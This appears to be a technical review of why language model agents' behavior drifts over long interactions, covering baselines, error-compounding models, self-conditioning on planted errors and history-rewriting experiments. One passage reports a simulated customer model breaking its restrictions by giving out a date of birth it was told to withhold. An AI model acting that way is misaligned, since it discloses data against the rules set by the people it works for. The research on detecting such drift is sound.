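# Why the Behavior of Language Model Agents Drifts over Long Interactions, and How to Detect It

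## What counts as drift, and compared with what

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, acts in repeated steps. At each step, the model reads a record of what has happened so far and produces an output, such as a message, a bid or a command. The program then adds the output and its result to the record. Software companies run agents through hundreds of steps on a single task, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Behavioral drift is a change in an agent's behavior that develops over many steps, even though nobody has retrained the model or rewritten its instructions.

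Suppose a shop uses an agent to sell refurbished phones, one buyer per round. The shop tells it to get a good price and never go below 60 dollars. In the first ten rounds, the agent sells at 80 dollars on average. Around round forty, it settles for 70, though the model and the instruction haven't changed. Whether the agent has drifted depends on what one expected of it in round forty, and more than one expectation is reasonable. The later buyers may have had less money, a human seller might also have accepted less, and 70 is still well above the 60-dollar minimum.

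### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The phone seller would run on the same one:

1. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the instruction, a description of the available tools and the first observation, here a buyer's offer.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces an output, which may be a reply or a request to use a tool.
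3. The program carries out the action and collects the result.
4. It appends the output and the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The model reads the whole lengthened text, and the cycle starts over.

The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, and the history is the part of the context that records earlier turns. A turn, or round, is one exchange in which the model receives input and produces an output or action. Bolin counts everything between a user's message and the final reply as one turn, however many tool calls that takes, while *How the agent loop works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, counts each round trip to the tools as a turn. "Fifty turns" can therefore mean very different amounts of text.

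Codex sends stateless requests, which means that the server does not rely on a stored conversation from one call to the next. The program sends everything again each time, and the old prompt forms the exact beginning of the new one. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's weights, $c_t$ for the context at turn $t$, $y_t$ for the output and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that follows:

$$y_t \sim P_\theta(y \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + y_t + o_{t+1}$$

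The plus signs mean "append". With $\theta$ fixed, the probabilities at round forty can differ from those at round ten only because $c_{40}$ differs from $c_{10}$. If someone pasted the context of round forty into a fresh copy of the model, the copy would have the same odds of settling for 70 dollars. The agent has no tiredness or mood stored outside the context. Notes that it saves to a file affect its behavior only once it reads them back into the context.

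Chance and changes in the environment complicate this a little. The program usually draws each output at random from the model's probabilities, so a low price in round forty may be due to chance. That output then goes into the history, where it can influence later rounds. Changes in the environment, such as buyers having less money, also reach the model through the context, but they start outside the agent.

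A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the context nears that limit, the program compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the program inserts into every request.

### A definition and four baselines

Researchers use the word "drift" in different ways. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes persona drift as a progressive divergence from an assigned role. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses the word for the moment when an agent begins to lose sight of its goal, as distinct from a crash or a single wrong answer. Both uses fit a broader definition of drift as a change in behavior that the task does not call for and that persists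 or grows as the number of turns increases.

The definition includes "persists" because not all drift is slow. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, found that some models departed from their usual assistant persona almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The models were given a session that another model had produced, so the result shows how a long context affects a model but does not yet show the effect of a model's own earlier output.

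A change also needs something to be a change from. Studies use four baselines.

The agent's own first turns are the cheapest, since any long record contains them. The instruction is the natural choice where somebody has set a goal, as when *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) puts agents in charge of a simulated stock-trading fund and checks whether they keep to maximizing profit. People in the same position are a third baseline. The fourth is a reference model that reads the same history. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, turn this last comparison into a number for each turn:

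$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \parallel p_t)$$

Here $q_t$ holds the tested model's probabilities for what to write next, and $p_t$ holds those of the reference, GPT-4.1, which is also given the original goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two agree and rises as the tested model gives high probability to words that are unlikely under the reference. Dongre and colleagues do not treat GPT-4.1 as the truth and note that another reference could give different estimates.

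The phone seller's record, 80 dollars early and 70 late, comes out differently against each baseline. All the figures are invented.

| Baseline | Baseline price, rounds 1–10 | Baseline price, rounds 31–40 | Agent's gap, early | Agent's gap, late | Possible drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own first turns | 80 | 80 | 0 | −10 | Yes |
| Instruction: never below 60 | 60 or more | 60 or more | No breach | No breach | No |
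| Human sellers, similar buyers | 84 | 74 | −4 | −4 | No, a constant gap |
| Reference model, same history | 81 | 80 | −1 | −10 | Yes |

Even the "yes" rows are less conclusive than they seem. If the later buyers really were poorer, the lower price was good salesmanship. The "no" for the instruction applies only to the half that can be checked, because whether 70 dollars is "a good price" is debatable.

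The right baseline depends on what the agent is for. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) distinguishes agents that deal directly with people or other agents from agents that researchers use as proxies for people. A shop owner doesn't need an agent to bargain like a human, as long as it follows the instruction. But a researcher who uses the agent to learn how human sellers behave needs to compare it with humans.

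### Constant gaps, accumulated errors and learning

The gap at turn $t$ is $g_t = a_t - b_t$, the agent's behavior minus the baseline's. Drift requires $g_t$ to move away from its initial value, so a large gap that stays constant is only a difference.

Much of the literature comparing models with people reports differences between them. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collects comparisons from strategic games, including one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and people 37%. A one-shot game has only one round, so this gap cannot be evidence of drift. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compared behavior across rounds. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays their own bid, the model's average scaled deviation from the optimal bid was 0.2523 in the first five of fifteen rounds and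 0.2524 in the last five. The deviation barely changed, so the agents showed neither drift nor learning.

The divergence that Dongre and colleagues measured looks similar. In simulated customer-service conversations, it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three models they tested and stayed in a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. Most of this divergence is a persistent difference between smaller models and GPT-4.1. But the conversations were short (a companion rewriting task ran for eight turns), so they are weak evidence about behavior at round forty.

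Errors that accumulate over a task are easier to mistake for drift. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in a constant 2% of its steps will fail about 18% of ten-step tasks and 55% of forty-step tasks. Its success rate per task falls as tasks get longer, even though it is as reliable at step forty as at step one. The error rate per step is therefore the better measure to plot.

Learning is hard to distinguish from drift because it is also a change that grows with the turns. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark in which models bid and bargain for cards, Gemini 3 Flash raised its bidding intensity about tenfold between the early and the late game. This is adaptation, because players come under pressure to complete their sets late in the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite bid at 2.07 early and 2.08 late, and the benchmark's analysis counts this steadiness as a failure to adapt. In one game, DeepSeek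 v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody bid against it. The task clearly did not call for that, but it isn't obviously drift, because the model may have had the habit of outbidding itself from the first of those rounds. Whether its behavior changed depends on whether one measures the size of the bid or the decision to raise it.

*SCARCE* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" to mean any shift in the mix of strategies that coding agents use when they bargain with one another. Over 22 rounds, the strategies shifted in different directions for different models. Some of these shifts may be sensible adjustments, which the stricter definition would not count as drift. For example, agents that could revise their bids mid-negotiation made fewer rules early on and more later, and *SCARCE* suggests that they may have done so because constant renegotiation was burdensome.

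Differences in behavior can also be noise. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) studies what happens when a developer swaps one model for another, but its rule that a difference counts only if it exceeds the variation between independent runs of the same agent applies to drift too. One record of forty rounds cannot meet that test because it comes from a single run.

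### Candidate causes

Drift can only arise through the context, so every proposed cause is a claim about how a longer or different context changes the model's behavior. One is context accumulation, the effect of the context's growth itself. Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* reports that models recall information from the context less accurately as it gets longer, even before it is full. Another is self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err because its history contains its own errors. A third is loyalty to earlier answers, in which the model gives its previous answer or decision more weight than the evidence warrants. The last is loss of the original instruction, either because newer text outweighs it or because compaction drops it.

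In an ordinary record, several possible causes of drift increase together. At round forty, the context is longer than at round ten and contains more of the agent's mistakes and commitments, and the instruction is further back. We can therefore learn little about why an agent drifts just by watching it drift. Finding the cause requires changing one of these factors while holding the others constant.

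### Why people belong among the baselines

People's behavior also changes over forty rounds, most clearly in the public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group does best if everyone gives, but each individual does best by giving nothing. People typically start by giving around half their tokens, and in Teo's human data contributions then fall by 0.91 tokens a round. When Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, average contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

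An agent can diverge from human behavior even when its own behavior stays constant. These agents barely changed from their first turns, but the gap between them and people changed by more than a token every round. Over ten rounds, that adds up to about half of what a player has available to give.

What the flat line means depends on why people give less over time, and researchers disagree about that. One explanation is that players learn with practice that giving does not pay. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, followed 94 people through up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection in each game came earlier and earlier until the pattern settled after about a week, with roughly 40% of players still refusing to defect first. The rival explanation is reciprocity, in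 which people give less because others do. People do respond to their partners in general. In a meta-analysis of 68 studies of repeated trust games, Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, found that the partner's rate of reciprocation had by far the largest influence on how trust changed between the first round and the last.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) ran a repeated public goods game that separated information about others' decisions from information about players' own payoffs, and they favor learning as the explanation. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, give that view some support. They asked 134 people in each of ten periods how they would respond to each possible move by a partner. Only 26% kept the same strategy throughout. Many who began by matching their partner's generosity ended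 up giving nothing whatever the partner did, and almost nobody changed in the opposite direction.

If the human decline in giving comes from learning, Teo's agents failed to learn. If it comes from reciprocity, the result is harder to interpret, because the agents were playing with copies of themselves. A player who would respond to free-riding by free-riding has little to respond to when nobody starts. When Teo asked three of the models directly how much they would give at various levels of giving by others, only the largest responded about as strongly as people do. The two smaller ones responded more weakly.

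Fatigue is a less certain part of the human baseline. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline of attention with time on task one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, looked for worsening judgment among staff of a medical advice line and found none. The human fatigue curve therefore needs to be measured for each task used as a comparison.

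Models' cooperation can decline over the rounds of a game. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents playing a game called the "Teamwork Game" cut their contributions from 75% to 55% of their endowment over five rounds. The paper attributes this decline to the fading effect of the game's friendly name. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation collapsed in the last rounds of a ten-round game.

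In stock trading, by contrast, the human baseline includes changes in trading style. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents through year-long simulated markets and tested whether they kept or changed their style as behavioral finance predicts real investors do. For example, loss aversion should make investors keep their current style after losses. The agents only partly matched the theories. An agent that never changed its style would have looked stable compared with its own first turns, but it would have imitated investors poorly.

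## What theory predicts when a model reads its own output

After each turn, an agent's output, including any mistakes, becomes part of the text it reads next. A mistake might have no effect on later turns, make further mistakes more likely, or shift the agent's behavior temporarily. Researchers have built a simple mathematical model of each possibility, and the models predict different curves for how behavior changes over a long run.

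### A constant error rate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting through $t$ steps is $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the horizon, the task length at which the success rate drops to a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

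If a model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$, its chance of getting every step right falls to 50% after $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$, or about 69, steps. This length is its 50% horizon. The decline is not drift, because accuracy per step stays constant.

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same arithmetic to argue that autoregressive models are "doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and read each token back before choosing the next. If every token has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. LeCun repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

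Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with what models write. Under them, a 1,000-token answer with $e = 1\%$ would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts, yet models produce coherent text several pages long.

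Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, explain this by dividing tokens into two groups. A small number $k$ of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk, and the rest are nearly safe:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, reliability falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. But in the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and reliability still falls exponentially, though at a slower rate. They describe their model as a synthesis of others' findings and have not fitted it to data.

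A more serious problem for the argument is that a model can recover from its errors. A commenter on the online essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argued that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. If an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning (invented figures), it ends up off track about 9% of the time, no matter how long it runs. Whether recovery is possible depends on the task, though. A coding agent can fix a bug it introduced earlier, but the phone seller can't take back a phone that it sold too cheaply.

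Even without recovery, small gains in accuracy lengthen the horizon considerably. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the 50% horizon to about 138 steps, and raising it to 0.999 extends the horizon to about 693. LeCun's defenders find this discouraging because halving the error rate only doubles the length, while Sinha and colleagues find it encouraging because an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish.

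### What success curves can and cannot show

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error model to real agents. He suggested that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gap is larger in the data he used, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

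In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to change, and the fit implied a falling rate for every model. Taken at face value, this would mean that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose an agent fails 0.1% of steps in half its tasks and 5% of steps in the other half, and neither rate changes. Pooling the tasks gives a failure rate of about 2.5% at the first step but only 0.5% at the fiftieth, because by then the agent has failed most of the hard tasks and most of those still running are easy.

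Repeating each task gives more information. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, succeeding twice at a task of length $t$ is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long:

$$e^{-\lambda t}\cdot e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda (2t)}$$

If the failure rate rises during a task, the double-length task is harder than two separate runs. Zhao applied this test to data from METR, the evaluation organization behind the horizon measurements, and found no model with a clearly falling rate. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, that pattern disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people. Even a clearly rising rate could mean either that the agent gets worse as it goes or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents.

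Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, avoided mixing steps of different difficulty by having models repeat one simple operation many times. The models shifted every letter in a string, added long integers or multiplied strings of quantum operators. The constant-error model did not fit any of the 19 accuracy curves. Accuracy stayed high for short answers, then collapsed faster than exponentially around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

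Early errors can't have lowered accuracy by causing later ones within the same answer. Until the first error occurs, the model has no errors to react to, so the chance of a flawless answer is $p^t$ however badly the model would have behaved afterwards. Something else must have lowered accuracy, possibly the longer inputs that came with the longer problems. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, so a mistake in one answer could have affected the next. The models may also have made mistakes in their reasoning that did not show up in the answer.

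For the same reason, counting only flawless runs cannot reveal whether errors affect later turns, because it leaves out everything after the first error. Sinha and colleagues therefore score each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous result, even if that result was already wrong.

### Feedback from earlier errors

The theoretical case for feedback starts with a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias. In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a text that somebody else wrote, but in use it reads more and more of its own output. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains that the model treats what it has already written as part of the given input, so its errors carry forward.

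Robotics researchers had met the same problem in imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that learns to drive from a good driver's recordings sees almost no examples of a car halfway off the road. Its first small steering error puts it in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it's more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows:

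$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in situations the expert visits. Each step can cost at most 1. $T$ is squared because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and that mistake can ruin up to $T$ steps.

This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem that behaves much like it. In that problem, a predictor with a 1% error rate after correct input would average 0.4 mistakes in 40 steps if somebody kept correcting its input. When it reads its own output instead, their formula gives an average of 6.4 mistakes in 40 steps and 20.4 in 80, so doubling the length more than triples the mistakes.

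The extra error grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps and the learner has trained on the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to provide that training. The learner performs the task, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the developers add those answers to the training data and train the learner again.

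Even in robotics, compounding errors can matter less than missing information. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why robots often do better when they carry out several planned actions before looking again. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng and colleagues used a variant of DAgger to reduce compounding and found that compounding did matter, but less than a gap in the robots' information. The computer programs that demonstrated the tasks had acted partly on what had happened earlier, while the robots saw only the two most recent observations.

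The expert a language model imitates is everyone who wrote its training text. A commenter on *Contra LeCun* described a model that writes, while analyzing a chess game, that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no good example of how to continue and proceeds as if the capture had happened. The commenter argued that the remedy, a huge collection of model errors with corrections, was unlikely ever to exist. But developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good results. This gives it practice dealing with its own mistakes without anyone having to write corrections.

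A model can also continue a flawed record even when it could do better, because basic training rewards it for predicting what comes next in a document, and some documents are full of errors. Suppose that 95% of the bookkeepers in the training text get 2% of their sums wrong, and the other 5% get half of them wrong. If a ledger shows one mistake in ten entries, the next entry still has about a 2% chance of being wrong. With three mistakes in ten, that chance rises to 44%, because the ledger probably belongs to one of the careless bookkeepers. A model that predicts ledgers well would therefore make more mistakes after seeing several, even if it could do the sums correctly.

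Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors after reading a history with planted errors in it. They suggest that this resembles in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The ability that lets a model follow good examples would also lead it to repeat its own mistakes. If so, making a model better at prediction won't necessarily fix the problem, but rewarding it for correct results might.

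The effect of feedback over a long run depends on its strength. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let the error rate at the next turn be

$$e_{t+1} = 0.02 + b\,s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the share of turns so far that contained an error, and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. The error rate settles at the level that reproduces itself, $0.02/(1-b)$. That is 4% for $b = 0.5$ and 20% for $b = 0.9$. For $b = 0.98$ or more, the rate climbs all the way to 100%. The table gives averages over many runs.

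| Feedback strength $b$ | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Turn 40 | Turn 100 | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant error) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 6.5% | 8.3% | 9.4% | 20% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 7.4% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 100% |

Agents approach these limits slowly, because each new error changes the share of errors in the history less as the history gets longer. At turn 100, the error rates of an agent headed for 20% errors and one headed for total failure differ by only about two percentage points. If only the last ten turns counted, the agent with $b = 0.9$ would reach an error rate of about 18% by turn 100. How quickly an agent deteriorates depends on both how strongly it reacts to errors and how much weight it gives to recent turns.

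Individual runs can also differ widely from the average. With $b = 0.9$, an agent that makes a mistake on its first turn has a 92% chance of making another on its second, compared with 2% for an agent that got its first turn right. Real models are unlikely to react that sharply to one error, but any feedback of this type will produce some runs with many mistakes from early on and others with almost none.

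### Equilibrium

With weak feedback, the error rate levels off. Dongre and colleagues argue that this is the normal pattern in long conversations, and that something pulls a model back when it drifts. They test this by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tested model and GPT-4.1.

To calculate a KL divergence, one divides the tested model's probability for each possible next word by the reference's probability for that word. One then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighting each by the tested model's probability for the word. If the phone seller is equally likely to accept or reject an offer, and the reference would accept it 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. If the reference would accept it only 0.1% of the time, the divergence rises to 2.76.

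Dongre and colleagues describe the change in divergence from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The term $g_t(D_t)$ is the systematic tendency of the divergence $D_t$ to rise or fall from its current level, $\eta_t$ is bounded random variation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. An equilibrium $D^*$ is a level at which the expected change is zero. If $g_t$ pushes the divergence down when it is above $D^*$ and up when it is below, the divergence stays near $D^*$.

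They derive from this an upper bound on the distance from equilibrium at turn $t$, equal to the sum of two terms. The first is the starting distance multiplied by $\lambda^t$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so the effect of the starting point fades. The second is the difference between the largest possible random change and the average strength of the corrections, divided by $1-\lambda$.

The fading follows from assuming a pull toward equilibrium, so the bound isn't evidence that the pull exists. The bound also fails when corrections are stronger than the noise, because it eventually becomes negative, and a distance can't be negative. Dongre and colleagues call the bound interpretive and don't claim it holds for all models.

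The case for equilibrium therefore rests on two experiments. In the first, models rewrote a passage over eight turns, keeping to three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit while the user pressed them to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), exceeded the word limit on turns 2 and 3, then met it again after a reminder on turn 4. Average divergence settled at about 15 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the 8B model.

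The second experiment used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. Dongre and colleagues studied this simulated customer, which had a goal and a set of restrictions. It sometimes broke the restrictions, for example by giving out a date of birth that it was supposed to withhold. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. With the reminders, the average rating that a judge model gave the customer's behavior rose from between 2.7 and 2.9 to between 3.3 and 3.4 on a five-point scale.

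The reminders probably helped, but the evidence for a restoring force is weak. Dongre and colleagues plotted each change in divergence against the current level and found that high values tended to fall and low values to rise. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama 70B and −1.43 for Llama 8B. But the slope would also be about −1 if each turn's divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of the turn before, just as an unusually high die roll tends to be followed by a lower one.

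An eight-turn run has only seven such changes to fit, and some of the estimates are odd. With reminders, the slope for Llama 8B was −2.44, which would imply swings that grow from turn to turn. The reminders also appeared to lower Llama 8B's equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 but raise Llama 70B's slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

Using GPT-4.1 as the reference causes a further problem because it reads the same history as the tested model. If a long history pushes both models toward accepting low offers, the divergence between them can stay flat while both drift. GPT-4.1 also gets a fresh statement of the original goal, which may protect it somewhat, but nobody can confirm that from the divergence alone. The tested models were all open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

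### Telling the models apart

| What to observe | Constant error | Feedback | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at each turn, including turns after an error | Flat | Rises, then may level off | Varies around a stable level |
| Later turns of runs that began badly | No worse than other runs | Worse than other runs | Worse at first, then similar |
| Later turns after a researcher adds errors to the history | No change | More errors, in line with the number added | A temporary change |
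| Later turns after a researcher corrects the history | No change | Fewer errors | Little lasting change |

The first two rows require only ordinary records, but they are easy to misread. If some tasks are harder than others, runs that begin badly will tend to end badly, even when no error causes another. Zhao found this problem of mixed difficulty in the success curves. Comparing repeated runs of the same task reduces it.

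Changing the history is more informative because the task stays the same. If added errors make later turns worse, the constant-error model is wrong. Distinguishing feedback from equilibrium takes longer, because errors also level off under weak feedback and the effect of a few added errors fades as correct turns accumulate. The researcher has to vary the number of added errors and follow the agent for many turns. A persistent rise in errors is evidence of strong feedback, while a quick return to the earlier level is evidence of a restoring force.

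A decline that remains when the history contains no errors must have another cause, such as the length of the context. Zhao therefore recommends stopping the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and adding errors to some of the runs.

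## Experiments that rewrite the conversation history

A model reads whatever history the program sends it, so a researcher can edit that history and see what the model does next. To test whether the phone seller's early bargains lead to later ones, a researcher could take the record of the first 39 rounds, replace the low-priced sales with higher-priced ones while keeping the text the same length, and have the model play round 40 many times. If the average price rises, the low-priced sales were holding it down, because nothing else in the context has changed. Edits like this can separate the effect of the context's length from the effect of its content.

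### A running sum over a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt. In the main experiment, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

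Suppose that "apple" is worth 5, "lemon" 7 and "grape" −4, and that the model makes one slip:

| Turn | Word | True total | Model's answer | Update correct? | Run still flawless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | lemon | 12 | 13 | No | No |
| 3 | grape | 8 | 9 | Yes | No |

Task accuracy is the share of runs with no errors so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct, even if it started from a wrong total. The error at turn 2 makes the run count as failed from then on, but it lowers turn accuracy only once. A fall in turn accuracy, rather than task accuracy, is therefore the sign that the model is getting worse.

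Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns also declined. The models did lookups alone or additions alone almost perfectly over long runs, but their accuracy fell when they had to carry a total from one turn to the next.

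To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in the same format, set the share of earlier answers that were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. These histories were equally long, so the additional loss must come from the errors, which is the evidence for self-conditioning.

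Larger models lost less accuracy as the conversation grew longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was fully correct. But their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose, so greater scale largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns but did not eliminate self-conditioning.

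These results rule out a constant error rate for these models on this task. They don't show how strong the feedback is over a long run, because measuring a model's errors at turn 100 after a prepared history doesn't show whether the model would recover if it continued on its own.

Gemma 3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in its context, and shorter windows worked better. A window removes old errors and shortens the context at the same time, so this result doesn't show which change helped. The method also suits this task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. But an agent selling phones with a three-round window would no longer see a discount it had promised ten rounds earlier.

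Asking the models to recheck their earlier work was less successful. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checking filled their context sooner. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

### Does thinking protect a model from its errors?

Developers train thinking models to write out reasoning before they answer. In the running-sum task, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter what share of the earlier answers contained planted errors, even when all of them were wrong.

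Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result rather than to produce the most likely continuation of the text. Alternatively, the models may have worked through each turn from scratch, because the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

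Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect. The Gemma 3 models still became less accurate as the share of errors rose. This test was less clean because Sinha and colleagues had to generate artificial reasoning for every past turn. The models stopped reasoning if earlier reasoning disappeared from the history.

Later experiments suggest that reinforcement learning alone may not be enough. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. In small open models, performance fell almost steadily, by at least a further 14%, as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers did not fix this. Adding artificial mistakes to the training conversations made performance after bad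 contexts 43% to 60% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Like DAgger in robotics, this training gave the models practice in the situations that their own errors create.

Thinking models also do worse when the history contains a failed attempt at the problem they are solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of these puzzles with no earlier attempt in the context, 43% after reading one wrong attempt and 25% after two.

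The newest models that Cheng and colleagues tested lost less accuracy. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5 dropped by at most about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro by at most about four. The open models' accuracy generally still dropped when the prompt stated plainly that the attempt was wrong. In the Game of 24, solutions written after a failed attempt were also more similar to it in structure than solutions written from scratch.

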